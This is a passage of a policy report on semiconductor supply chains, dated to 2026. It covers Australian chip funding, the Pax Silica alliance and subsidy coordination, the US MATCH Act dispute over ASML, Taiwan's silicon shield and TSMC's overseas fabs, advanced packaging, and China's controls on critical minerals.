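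### The narrower plans of 2026

By 2026 some supporters of an Australian chip industry had moved closer to the critics. In *Australia Needs an AI and Semiconductor Industrial Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Caio Gontijo of the University of Wollongong rejects leading-edge fabrication as an immediate priority because it is very expensive and a few companies dominate it. He would support compound semiconductors, sensors, chip design, advanced packaging and the processing of critical minerals. He suggests paying for some of this with mining royalties, and allowing public shareholdings or even state-owned companies where private investors won't wait long enough for a return.

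Gontijo also thinks Australia should use its position as an American ally and a large supplier of minerals to bargain with the United States for technology, joint research and a share of chip design, testing and packaging. He thinks it should seek investment and research partnerships from China at the same time. These aims could easily conflict, since Australia belongs to Pax Silica and American companies may not want to share chip technology with a country that also invites Chinese partners.

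In the industry's first national roadmap, published in October 2026, the Semiconductor Sector Service Bureau (S3B) likewise advises against trying to cover every stage of production. *Australia's first semiconductor roadmap calls for growth* (Salivio, 2026) reports that S3B favours materials, specialised technologies such as photonics and radio chips, services such as packaging and testing, and the design of finished products. The Australian sector had revenue of almost A$1 billion in 2025 and supported about 5,790 full-time jobs.

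The roadmap's headline is that Australia faces a "$20 billion choice". Deloitte's modelling for it forecasts a gain of A$5.3 billion by 2040 if the sector triples, and a loss of A$14.7 billion and almost 12,500 jobs if present constraints remain. These losses are hard to take at face value, because the sector now supports fewer than half that many jobs and, at its 2025 rate, would add only A$12.3 billion to the economy in fifteen years. The forecast losses must include growth that has not happened yet, or effects on other industries.

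Chip companies still disagree about building a foundry. Venkata Gutta, the head of Millibeam, which makes radio chips and is developing a counter-drone system, wants a small one that could supply the armed forces if foreign foundries stopped deliveries. Andrew Dzurak of the quantum computing company Diraq would start with packaging, add a less advanced foundry later, and consider a leading-edge one only after the industry had grown. Cathy Foley, a former chief scientist of Australia, would also start with packaging, along with design. In *Australia urged to back national semiconductor roadmap* (Mitchell, 2026), she describes a "missing middle" between research laboratories and commercial production, where companies lack equipment, capital and experienced staff. ASPI had wanted the ANFF pilot lines to fill this gap.

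Gutta's case differs from ASPI's because a defence foundry wouldn't need to make a profit. The government could treat it as insurance and pay for a few thousand wafers a year. It would then have to decide which military chips were worth the cost, since stockpiling might be cheaper for designs that rarely change.

### What governments have funded

Australia still had no national chip strategy in October 2026, and its governments have mostly funded individual companies. The National Reconstruction Fund Corporation, a federal fund, bought shares in two New South Wales chip businesses between April and June 2026, for A$10.2 million and A$40 million, according to its *Quarterly Investment Report* (2026). It has also invested A$20 million in Silicon Quantum Computing, which works on quantum computers and atomic-scale manufacturing. Together, the three investments make up less than 0.5% of the fund's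 A$15 billion. A separate federal programme gave the chip-packaging company Spark3D A$4.8 million, according to Electronics Online's *$6.9m funding to boost Aussie semiconductor packaging tech* (2026).

New South Wales has been the most active state. It founded S3B, a semiconductor bureau, with up to A$4 million over five years, partly to help local companies get access to foreign fabs, according to ITPro's *NSW government to set up $4 million semiconductor bureau*. It is also giving A$3 million to a facility that will package prototypes at two Sydney universities, according to *Tech Central Research and Innovation Infrastructure Fund Recipients*. Karen McKeown's *$300 million in the Advanced Manufacturing Readiness Facility* (2025) describes a much larger investment in Bradfield, a new city in Western Sydney, but the facility it funds serves manufacturers of all kinds. A second building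 in Bradfield is to house the country's first commercial plant for advanced chip packaging, according to the NSW Government's *Major projects cementing Western Sydney Aerotropolis as a centre for industry*.

Excluding the general manufacturing centre, these federal and state commitments total about A$82 million, roughly a twentieth of what ASPI proposed. Most of the money is going to companies with a particular technology to sell, and none is going to a foundry.

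One company wants to build a foundry in Toowoomba, Queensland. Queensland Semiconductor Initiative's *Australian Industry Participation Plan Summary* (2026) describes a plant costing between A$500 million and A$1 billion that would process 6-inch compound-semiconductor wafers and 8-inch silicon wafers. The plant would have a 1,000-square-metre cleanroom and make prototypes and short runs for defence, space, energy and medical companies. A federal authority approved the plan in March 2026, but the approval only covers how Australian suppliers can bid for work. The company still had to raise the money and buy the land.

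It hopes to be ready for pilot production in late 2027. But it expects to wait 12 to 18 months for its machines, so even if it ordered them in late 2026, some might not arrive until mid-2028. The same document gives a completion date of June 2032, which seems more realistic.

### New Zealand

New Zealand appears to have no comparable plan for a commercial fab. Its strengths are in research and specialised equipment. The MacDiarmid Institute, a network of university and government scientists, studies new materials for electronics, among other things. Buckley Systems, an Auckland company, has long made precision electromagnets for ion implanters, the machines that fire atoms into silicon. Such a company can sell to chipmakers everywhere without a fab at home. New Zealand's home market is even smaller than Australia's, so the objections about customers are stronger there.

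A small country can also design chips without making them. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hosts ‘CERN of semiconductor research’* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich have developed about 75 chips in ten years using RISC-V, a free set of basic processor instructions that they can use without permission from Intel or Arm. New Zealand's universities could do the same, but they would need a foreign foundry to make the chips.

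### What this would do for access to AI chips

A foundry working at 90 to 130 nm could not make useful AI processors. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. At 90 nm only about 1.5 million fit on a square millimetre, so the same circuit would cover about 53,000 square millimetres, more than one and a half 8-inch wafers. The chip would also be much slower and use far more electricity.

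Design skills wouldn't guarantee a supply of chips either. According to The Business Times' *What's stopping Asia's chipmakers from taking on Nvidia?*, the South Korean start-up FuriosaAI had to obtain TSMC capacity, high-bandwidth memory and packaging at the same time. It plans to make 20,000 AI chips in 2026, a fifth of the number that one of Europe's planned gigafactories would hold. An Australian designer would have to compete for the same manufacturing capacity, memory and packaging.

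Fabs built for older chips can make some of the other parts AI data centres need, such as power chips. The new Singapore fab will also make interposers, the layers of silicon wiring that connect processors to their memory. Australia could add a little to the world's supply of such parts, but it would have to export them to wherever companies assemble the processors and servers. Australian data centres would still have to wait for processors from abroad during a blockade of Taiwan.

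Packaging technology might give Australia more influence. Syenta, which grew out of the Australian National University, has developed an electrochemical way to make denser connections between chips. ANFF-NSW, the network's New South Wales branch, has Syenta as a client and reports that the method needs about 40% fewer steps and works in existing factories. The federal fund put about A$10 million into Syenta in April 2026, and the company aims to start production in 2027, according to AAP's *Next-generation AI could be powered by Aussie chips*.

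If large packaging companies came to depend on Syenta's method, Australia would have something to offer in return for AI chips. But an American investor co-led the funding round and Syenta is expanding into Arizona to be near its customers, so the US government might gain as much influence over the technology as the Australian government. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) points out that Australia also relies on the United States for the most advanced AI models. Australia's access to both the models and the processors will depend mainly on American companies and export rules, whatever it makes in Toowoomba or Bradfield.

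## Dividing the work among allied countries

Every national plan described so far leaves the country dependent on others. A fab in Arizona still needs Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresist, and Australia would still buy its AI processors abroad. Some researchers conclude that no country should try to build the whole supply chain itself. They want allied countries to concentrate on the steps they already do well, invest together in what is missing, and promise to keep supplying one another in a crisis.

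The case for dividing the work rests on these countries' combined strength. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated that the United States contributes 39% of the value of the world's chip supply chain. Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea together contribute another 53%, and China 6%. The group has strong companies at almost every step, but no member does alone. Varas and colleagues estimated in 2021 that making each region self-sufficient would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%.

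Thadani and Allen (2023) similarly argue in *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* that the United States needs its Indo-Pacific partners because it can't rebuild the whole chain by itself. They wrote the paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Another 2023 proposal, the "Semi7", was for a formal alliance of semiconductor-producing nations.

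Specialisation would leave the supply chain's chokepoints in place. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the chip supply chain has more than 50 points where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. Moving them all to allied countries would protect buyers from a hostile government, but not from an earthquake or a dispute between allies. An alliance would still need second sites for the riskiest steps, above all leading-edge fabrication.

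Promises to supply allies are also hard to believe. The United States and the EU both have emergency powers to put their own needs first, and a government facing a severe shortage at home would be under great pressure to use them.

### Outbidding each other for the same fab

Coordination is also meant to prevent a subsidy race, in which allies bid against each other for the same factory. Suppose a fab would cost its owner $6 billion more over its lifetime in either of two allied countries than in Taiwan, and each government thinks having the fab at home is worth $10 billion. A subsidy just above $6 billion would be enough to attract the fab, but each government gains by outbidding the other until the offers approach $10 billion. The winner then pays almost as much as the fab is worth to it, and the two countries still get only one fab.

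The governments could agree to offer no more than $6 billion and let the owner choose. Each would then have an even chance of gaining $4 billion, or $2 billion on average. But a government that secretly offered $6.1 billion would be certain to get the fab and would gain $3.9 billion. Such an agreement won't last unless each government can see what the other is offering.

A believable promise of supply would weaken the temptation to outbid a neighbour. Suppose a fab is worth $10 billion to its host and, with that promise, $5 billion to the country next door. Each country would rather gain $5 billion from its neighbour's fab than pay more than $6 billion to host one and gain less than $4 billion. But each would prefer the other to pay, so the fab might never get built. Sharing the subsidy solves this. If the host pays $5.5 billion and its partner pays $0.5 billion, both gain $4.5 billion and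 neither minds where the fab goes.

| Arrangement (billions of dollars) | Host pays | Partner pays | Host gains | Partner gains | Chipmaker's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding war | almost 10 | 0 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 4 |
| Agreed limit on subsidies | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared cost and a believable promise of supply | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

All this depends on whether the partner trusts the host's promise. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the host would keep it, the host's fab is worth $2.5 billion to the partner, and bidding up to $7.5 billion makes sense again.

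It is hard to tell how much real governments have overpaid. Germany raised its offer for Intel's Magdeburg fabs from €6.8 billion to €9.9 billion in June 2023, when American subsidies were also available. But Intel had enlarged the project by then and blamed energy and building costs, so some of the increase would probably have happened without a rival bidder. In the example, more than half of even the highest bid covers real extra costs, so coordination would save only the rest.

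Tariffs can also pull a fab from one ally to another, and unlike subsidies, they raise money for the government that imposes them. A limit on subsidies would not restrict the chip tariffs that the Trump administration has threatened.

### Three earlier attempts

The oldest forum grew out of a trade dispute. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that Japanese companies would stop selling chips below cost and that it would open its market to foreign chips. When the agreement lapsed in 1996, the two countries' industries founded the World Semiconductor Council, and European and South Korean companies soon joined. Taiwan's industry association joined later, followed by China's. Officials from the same places hold a yearly Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors, which Taiwan attends as "Chinese Taipei".

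The council has done useful work on tariffs and on cutting emissions from fabs. Its founders opened membership only to industries whose governments had abolished chip tariffs or promised to, a condition that is hard to reconcile with the American tariff of January 2026. In 2017 the governments adopted guidelines for giving subsidies openly and with respect for market forces. Nobody could enforce them, and within a few years most of the members had begun the large subsidy programmes described in earlier sections.

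Chip 4 was a smaller group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Biden administration proposed it in 2022, and senior officials met by video in February 2023 to discuss how to warn one another of shortages. South Korea was a reluctant member. China and Hong Kong bought more than half of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix had large memory fabs in China. The four never announced an agreement on who would make what.

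The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, founded in 2021, dealt with subsidies more directly. In December 2022 the two sides agreed to tell each other about public support for chipmakers and to share early warnings of shortages. At the council's last meeting under Biden, in April 2024, they extended both arrangements for three years. Exchanging information makes secret bids harder, but the two sides never limited what either could offer. Germany made its larger offer to Intel six months after the first agreement.

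### What the Pax Silica signatories promised

The Trump administration's version is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By early December 2026 there were 27, counting the EU as one. ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Paraguay signed in October.

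The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships in areas ranging from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. They intend to cooperate on screening investments and to act against dumping, meaning exports at unfairly low prices. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology.

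The countries come closest to promising supply when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They don't specify how much access they would provide or what would happen in a shortage. The text does not assign steps of chipmaking to particular countries, limit subsidies, or create a fund, a secretariat or a way to settle disputes.

Elcano describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduced no new chip policy, but expects it to create a hierarchy in which, during a disruption, allies would get priority over countries that are only customers. American officials may intend this, but the signatories have not agreed to it. Priority would also be worth less with 27 members than with seven, because more countries would be competing for the same chips.

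According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the State Department always meant Pax Silica to be more about AI than about chips. This explains the membership better than Elcano's view that the United States was choosing countries with frontier technology. Elcano's view would explain why India was missing at first, but India signed in February 2026, according to the Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica*. Later members such as Paraguay and El Salvador make no advanced chips, though Paraguay has plenty of hydroelectric power for data centres.

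Taiwan takes part but has not signed the declaration, probably because hardly any of the signatories recognise it as a state. In January 2026 its representatives and American officials signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Not signing makes little practical difference while the declaration is not binding. But an alliance that tried to guarantee supplies would have to include Taiwan, perhaps under another name as the governments' meeting does, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

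Ten of the signatories went further on 15 November 2026. In the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, they agreed on a common definition of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. The definition covers materials, know-how, means of production, finished goods, ports and data networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed so far include one on supply chains and one on secure industrial hubs. Agreeing on what counts as sensitive is a sensible start, because countries with different lists can't coordinate their controls, but the ten made no new promise to supply one another.

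No EU country was among them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign later that week.

### Money and projects so far

Pax Silica has produced several projects, though none would make advanced chips. In Panama, the State Department plans to pay for a platform that verifies where shipments of chips, minerals and AI equipment come from, so customs officers can clear approved cargo faster. Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* says other members could adopt the platform if the trial works. The department and Stanford University have also started a Foundry School, which offers seminars for the heads of manufacturing companies and is preparing a curriculum for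 member countries.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the cost of the Panama project at $50 million and mentions a proposed $250 million fund, but questions how the United States will finance and supervise either. The fund would cover less than 1% of one $30 billion fab. It might help a mine or a small materials plant but is far too small for the joint investment in fabs that supporters of specialisation have in mind.

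The largest plan is an industrial hub on 1,620 hectares at New Clark City in the Philippines. Philippine officials expect Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, to be the main tenant. The local development authority hoped to sign the agreement in November 2026, but President Trump visited Manila that month without signing it. *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica* (2026) quotes Best Chang, head of a Taiwanese chamber of commerce in the Philippines, as saying that without American commitments the plans "risk remaining plans on paper". Indigenous groups and farmers oppose the hub, and Human Rights Watch has warned that it would displace residents and strain water and power supplies.

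### Europe joins on its own terms

Europeans and Americans disagree about what joining Pax Silica means. Elcano, writing before the EU signed, argued that the United States preferred to deal with European countries one at a time and had left the EU as a guest. Finland and Sweden did sign separately. The Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June 2026, three weeks after proposing the Chips Act 2.0. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it presented signing as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

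Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to the Asia Society, and wants countries to rely on partnerships with the United States instead. The declaration is vague enough to suit both sides because its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", which for the Commission can include dependence on American companies, while Helberg seems to mean dependence on China.

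### The quarrel over ASML

The differences matter more for ASML's sales in China. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries a deadline to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking tools to China. If they missed it, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would cover all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and are one generation older than EUV. The Netherlands already bans EUV sales to China, and since 2023 it has also restricted sales of the best DUV machines.

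Chinese fabs now have more than 300 DUV machines. Their engineers can use them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors, without EUV by exposing each wafer several times, though this is slower and a smaller share of the chips work. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill, argues that China will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales to China is at risk.

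Opponents think the bill could cause the outcome Moolenaar fears. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese suppliers' share of chip-tool sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. ASML and its competitors also fund research with their Chinese revenue. Both arguments could be right over different periods. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's maintenance, the Chinese fabs' yields would fall within 12 to 18 months, whereas developing a competitive Chinese machine would probably take much longer.

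The Dutch government objects mainly to Congress making the decision for other countries. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against the bill on 23 June, the same week the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. He told Bloomberg that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands must happen "on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. The Pax Silica declaration supports his position by referring to each country's "respective policies", but it doesn't bind Congress.

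Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". His French colleague said the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies, as The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports.

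Critics in Europe also complain that Washington let Nvidia sell AI chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales there. That complaint has weakened since early December, when congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, along with a measure that would block sales of Nvidia's newer processors to China for at least 18 months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they also softened the act's maintenance provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. Congress has yet to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for decades.

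The Netherlands has concentrated on one step of chip production and does it better than anyone else, but the United States, its largest ally, is now preparing to decide whom it may sell to. This is a discouraging precedent for an alliance based on specialisation. Other governments may conclude that specialising exposes them to pressure from allies, and that making a wider range of products at home would be safer. The United States could reply that its own toolmakers would lose sales too, since Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does.

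The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. How much Trump can offer him depends on the final text. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the measure, the Senate's version set a 150-day deadline, extendable once by up to 90 days. The House's version allowed 240 days but barred the administration from using its waiver to accept allied rules weaker than America's. Under the House's terms, Jetten could negotiate little except what the Netherlands gets in return for complying.

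## Continuing to rely on Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's government would prefer other countries to keep buying leading-edge chips from Taiwan and to help keep the peace there. Its representative in Singapore, Tung, argues that secure chip supplies are inseparable from peace in the Taiwan Strait, and he describes TSMC's fabs abroad as extending its Taiwanese ones rather than replacing them. Taiwan has an interest in this view, but a buyer with no loyalty to Taiwan could share it.

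While AI chips are scarce, the best argument for continuing to rely on Taiwan and South Korea is speed. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and said it would reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). The second Arizona fab, which will also make 3 nm chips, will have taken nearly five years from announcement to volume production. TSMC had probably prepared for the Tainan fab before announcing it, so the real difference is smaller, but Taiwan is still the fastest source of additional AI chips.

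Advanced chips also cost less to make in Taiwan. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take almost two percentage points off its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) in 2026, and three to four points in later years, according to NOWnews.

Nobody else has matched TSMC's skill at developing new processes. In July 2026 TSMC reported that close to 90% of the 256-megabit SRAM test arrays made on its A14 process worked, about two years before volume production. Rapidus was still struggling with SRAM in November on a process one generation older. The skill of running an established process is easier to transfer. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that defect density in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's (TSMC (2026)).

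TSMC is a near-monopolist, but it has shown some restraint on prices. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four or five times over, because its customers could not survive it. He also envied the memory companies' gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was 67.7%. Memory makers compete with one another, yet they were earning more on each dollar of sales than TSMC. But TSMC's restraint has limits, since its margin was already well above the 56% it calls achievable in the long term.

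### How the silicon shield is supposed to work

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island. China buys many of these chips, so it would lose supplies by starting a war. The United States also needs them, so it has a reason to defend Taiwan, and China has a reason to expect that it will.

A simple model shows when the chips would make a difference. Let V be the value that China's leaders place on taking Taiwan, and M the cost of the fighting and sanctions, leaving out chips. L is what China would lose by losing Taiwan's chips, p is the chance that the United States intervenes, and W is the extra cost to China if it does. An attack looks worthwhile when

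V > M + L + pW

and China's leaders are indifferent when the two sides are equal. Chips add L and may also increase p. Suppose V is 100, M is 60 and W is 100, and that without the chip industry the chance of American intervention would be 30%. The expected cost is then 60 + 30 = 90, and the attack looks worthwhile. If chips add a loss of 5 and raise the chance of intervention to 40%, the cost becomes 60 + 5 + 40 = 105, and it doesn't.

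In this example, the chips change China's decision only if V is between 90 and 105. China wouldn't attack if V were below 90, and would attack despite the chips if V were above 105. Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, has argued that China's leaders don't weigh losses in a way that people in democracies find rational. If he is right, V may be far above the range in which the chips would prevent an attack.

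China would probably also lose less from an attack than it once did. The United States restricts sales to China of the best AI chips that TSMC makes, and Taiwan's economy ministry said in November 2026 that it was preparing its own controls on high-end chips to preserve the silicon shield (聯合新聞網). Taiwan's controls may preserve its technological lead, but they would also reduce what China stands to lose by attacking. China still imports large numbers of other Taiwanese chips, so it would still lose something. But if its leaders care mainly about the race with the United States, stopping the fabs might appeal to them, because American AI companies would lose far more than Chinese ones.

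Seizing the fabs would do China little good, because they could not run for long without foreign chemicals, software and ASML's support.

American dependence on Taiwanese chips gives Washington a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker reason to fight once one has started, because the fabs would probably have stopped already and fighting would not restart them soon. A president who cared mainly about chips might instead press Taiwan to accept a settlement. Chips are also light enough to export by air, so China could stop ships and still let chips out. A total blockade could cost the world economy $2.5 trillion to $5 trillion, by various estimates, but one that let chips through would give the United States much less reason to intervene.

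The historical evidence for the silicon shield is weak. China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC became important, but it didn't invade in the decades before TSMC existed either. The difficulty of crossing the strait and the American navy could explain the lack of an invasion in both periods.

### Whether fabs abroad weaken the shield

Taiwanese politicians argued about the shield in February 2026, after TSMC said it was considering making 3 nm chips in Kumamoto. Hsu Yu-chen of the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, said the shield would become a "broken window". Hung Yu-hsiang of the smaller Taiwan People's Party thought it was getting thinner but would not collapse immediately. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin replied that the Kumamoto fab would raise the overseas share of TSMC's advanced capacity by only one or two percentage points (聯合新聞網).

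Chip production in Arizona probably reduces American dependence on Taiwan by more than its share of TSMC's advanced capacity. If Arizona had a fifth of that capacity, the United States could use those chips in a crisis for its most urgent needs, such as weapons and communications, and go without many other chips. That fifth of the supply would probably prevent much more than a fifth of the harm.

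But an American military with a secure supply of chips could also fight for longer, which makes intervention more believable. Washington has also linked its goodwill to Taiwanese investment, as its trade deal with Taiwan shows. In the model, moving some fabs to Arizona could therefore raise or lower p. If p fell from 40% to 37%, China's expected cost would be 102 and the attack would still not look worthwhile. The decision would change only if p fell below 35%.

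For a buyer, the more certain effect of having fabs in separate places is that it spreads the risk. Fabs in Arizona would keep running after an earthquake in Taiwan, which the shield can't prevent. Taiwan has more reason to worry about TSMC moving a very large share of its production abroad, but TSMC has not planned to do that.

### Which rule limits TSMC abroad

Taiwan has no general law that keeps TSMC's foreign fabs a fixed number of process generations behind its Taiwanese ones. The government approves large foreign investments case by case. Press reports often describe stricter rules, partly because officials have contradicted one another.

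Until early 2025, Taiwan required its chipmakers to keep their overseas fabs at least one generation behind those at home, a limit known as N-1. In November 2024, the economy minister told legislators that TSMC therefore could not yet make 2 nm chips overseas (Taipei Times, 2024). Two months later the government dropped the limit, which it had designed with China in mind. The minister said companies should make their own decisions (Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions*).

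That spring Taiwan's parliament amended the Industrial Innovation Act to give the government more power over investments abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* took this to mean that N-1 would apply, but noted that it would be hard to say which process was newest once TSMC had both an improved 2 nm process and A16. In December 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy head of Taiwan's science council, described a stricter limit of two generations, or N-2. He said TSMC could take its 1.6 nm process abroad only after reaching 1.4 or 1.2 nm in Taiwan (自由財經's *護國神山設防線！外媒曝台積電先進製程「N-2才准出海」*).

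Kung contradicted this on 5 February 2026, saying that the required gap applies only to investment in China, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電熊本二廠導入3奈米 龔明鑫：增加1廠提高先進製程2％海外占比*. A gap still arises elsewhere, because TSMC develops each process in Taiwan and moves it abroad only after mass production has succeeded there. By then Taiwan has moved on to something newer, as Kung put it in 廖's *我半導體赴美關鍵技術N-2？*.

Kung's statement carries more weight than Lin's because it is more recent and his ministry conducts the reviews. On 31 March the ministry approved 3 nm production in Kumamoto, according to Tseng and Shih. On 2 July it let TSMC put another $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary for wafer fabs and advanced packaging (聯合新聞網's *經濟部通過200億美元增資美國TSMC 建置12吋晶圓廠及先進封裝廠*).

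N-2 may still apply despite these approvals. Kumamoto is due to start making 3 nm chips in 2028, when TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14. A14 is two generations newer, so the fab might comply with N-2. The third Arizona fab, planned for 2 nm and A16 by the end of the decade, would be a better test of whether the rule still applies if TSMC tried to open it early.

In February 2026 the government also added the manufacturing technology for gate-all-around transistors, the type in IBM's 2 nm process, to its export control list. TSMC uses these transistors from 2 nm onwards, so it probably needs permission to transfer that technology even after the government approves the investment.

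The Kuomintang wants stricter controls, and has proposed a chip security law that would keep the most advanced research and production in Taiwan, limit the size of foreign fabs and require parliament's consent before companies could transfer technology abroad. Kung objected that companies would respond by doing their research abroad so that they could use the results anywhere, and then "the silicon shield would no longer be a silicon shield" (聯合新聞網). TSMC is unlikely to move thousands of researchers soon, but it could place new research teams abroad, and it already plans a research centre in Arizona.

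### An AI chip made in Arizona in 2026

An Nvidia Blackwell processor from TSMC's first Arizona fab still depends on Taiwan and several other countries. TSMC developed the manufacturing process in Taiwan and continues to improve it there. Tung writes that even mature overseas fabs still depend heavily on experience and management methods from Taiwan. Since the defect rate in Arizona is now close to Taiwan's, engineers at the Arizona fab could probably keep making 4 nm chips without that help, but they would find it much harder to introduce the next process.

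The fab has had to import ordinary chemicals as well as Dutch machines and Japanese wafers and photoresist. Early in 2025 Wei said that TSMC was shipping sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Arizona. Suppliers have been filling some of these gaps. GlobalWafers opened a wafer plant in Texas in May 2025, and Taiwanese chemical companies have followed TSMC to Arizona.

Packaging is a more immediate problem. In August 2026, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026) reported that some AI chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC adds the HBM there, and most of it comes from South Korea. The substrate usually contains an insulating film from Ajinomoto of Japan. If China blockaded Taiwan in 2026, Arizona would continue to produce wafers, but Nvidia could turn few of them into working AI processors.

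Other packaging companies can do little to help. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's competing method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but a customer would have to redesign how its dies connect before switching. The other large American projects won't open for some time, and the table gives their announced dates.

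| Company and site | Work | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, New Mexico | joins dies using Intel's own methods | since January 2024 |
| Amkor, Arizona | advanced packaging and testing | early 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | stacks memory dies into HBM | second half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona | advanced packaging | building under way |

TSMC was applying for permits for its plant in January 2026 and had begun construction by August, according to 何. In October Wei said the company was still evaluating packaging capacity in the United States and discussing specifications with customers, so TSMC may have started the building before deciding exactly what equipment to put in it. Amkor allowed a little over two years between breaking ground and production. At the same pace, TSMC's plant would open in late 2028.

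Even then, SK Hynix would bring the memory dies for its Indiana plant from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and expects the first wafers in 2027, but it would also have to package HBM in the United States to supply the memory for a processor made entirely there.

American fabs don't bring independence in 2026, as critics say, but they will come closer to it by 2029. Securing the chip supply also doesn't require full independence. A chip that needs memory from South Korea, photoresist from Japan and packaging in Arizona would still depend on foreign suppliers, but a blockade of Taiwan would no longer be enough to stop its production. The packaging plants may therefore do more for American security over the next two years than another wafer fab would.

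### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

A fab moved out of Taiwan is still exposed to China's control over materials. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half of its refined germanium. It has required licences to export both since August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for about a year as part of a trade truce.

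An AI processor contains little gallium or germanium. Chipmakers use silicon-germanium in advanced transistors, and gallium compounds go into the lasers and some of the power chips that surround the processor in a data centre. A shortage would affect the rest of the AI server as well as the processor. Other countries can recover gallium from aluminium refining and germanium from zinc refining, but they would need time to build the plants.

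Chip fabs need rare earths mainly for their machines. The machines' motors and pumps use rare-earth magnets, and yttrium coatings protect etching chambers from plasma. China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, in April 2025. That October it announced much wider controls, with case-by-case review of exports for making chips at 14 nm and below. It then suspended the October controls for a year under the same truce.

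TSMC takes the threat seriously enough that in October 2026 it was in early talks with its suppliers about machines with fewer rare-earth components, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), which cites Reuters. China would probably tighten its controls in a war over Taiwan, so fabs in Arizona and Japan would need stocks of parts and materials just when the world most needed their chips.

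### South Korea's position

South Korea is harder to replace in memory, where it leads in HBM, than in logic chips. Kung said that Taiwanese companies lack HBM technology and that Taiwan has bought its supply from South Korea. He welcomed Micron's plan to make more HBM in Taiwan and share some technology with local companies. The plan would reduce Taiwan's dependence on South Korea, but it would expose even more of the AI supply chain to a blockade of Taiwan.

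South Korea's forecast share of advanced logic capacity is much smaller than Taiwan's, but Samsung is the only company that makes 2 nm-class processors, makes HBM and offers advanced packaging. It could in principle produce a complete AI processor without TSMC, but most customers have no design for Samsung's process.

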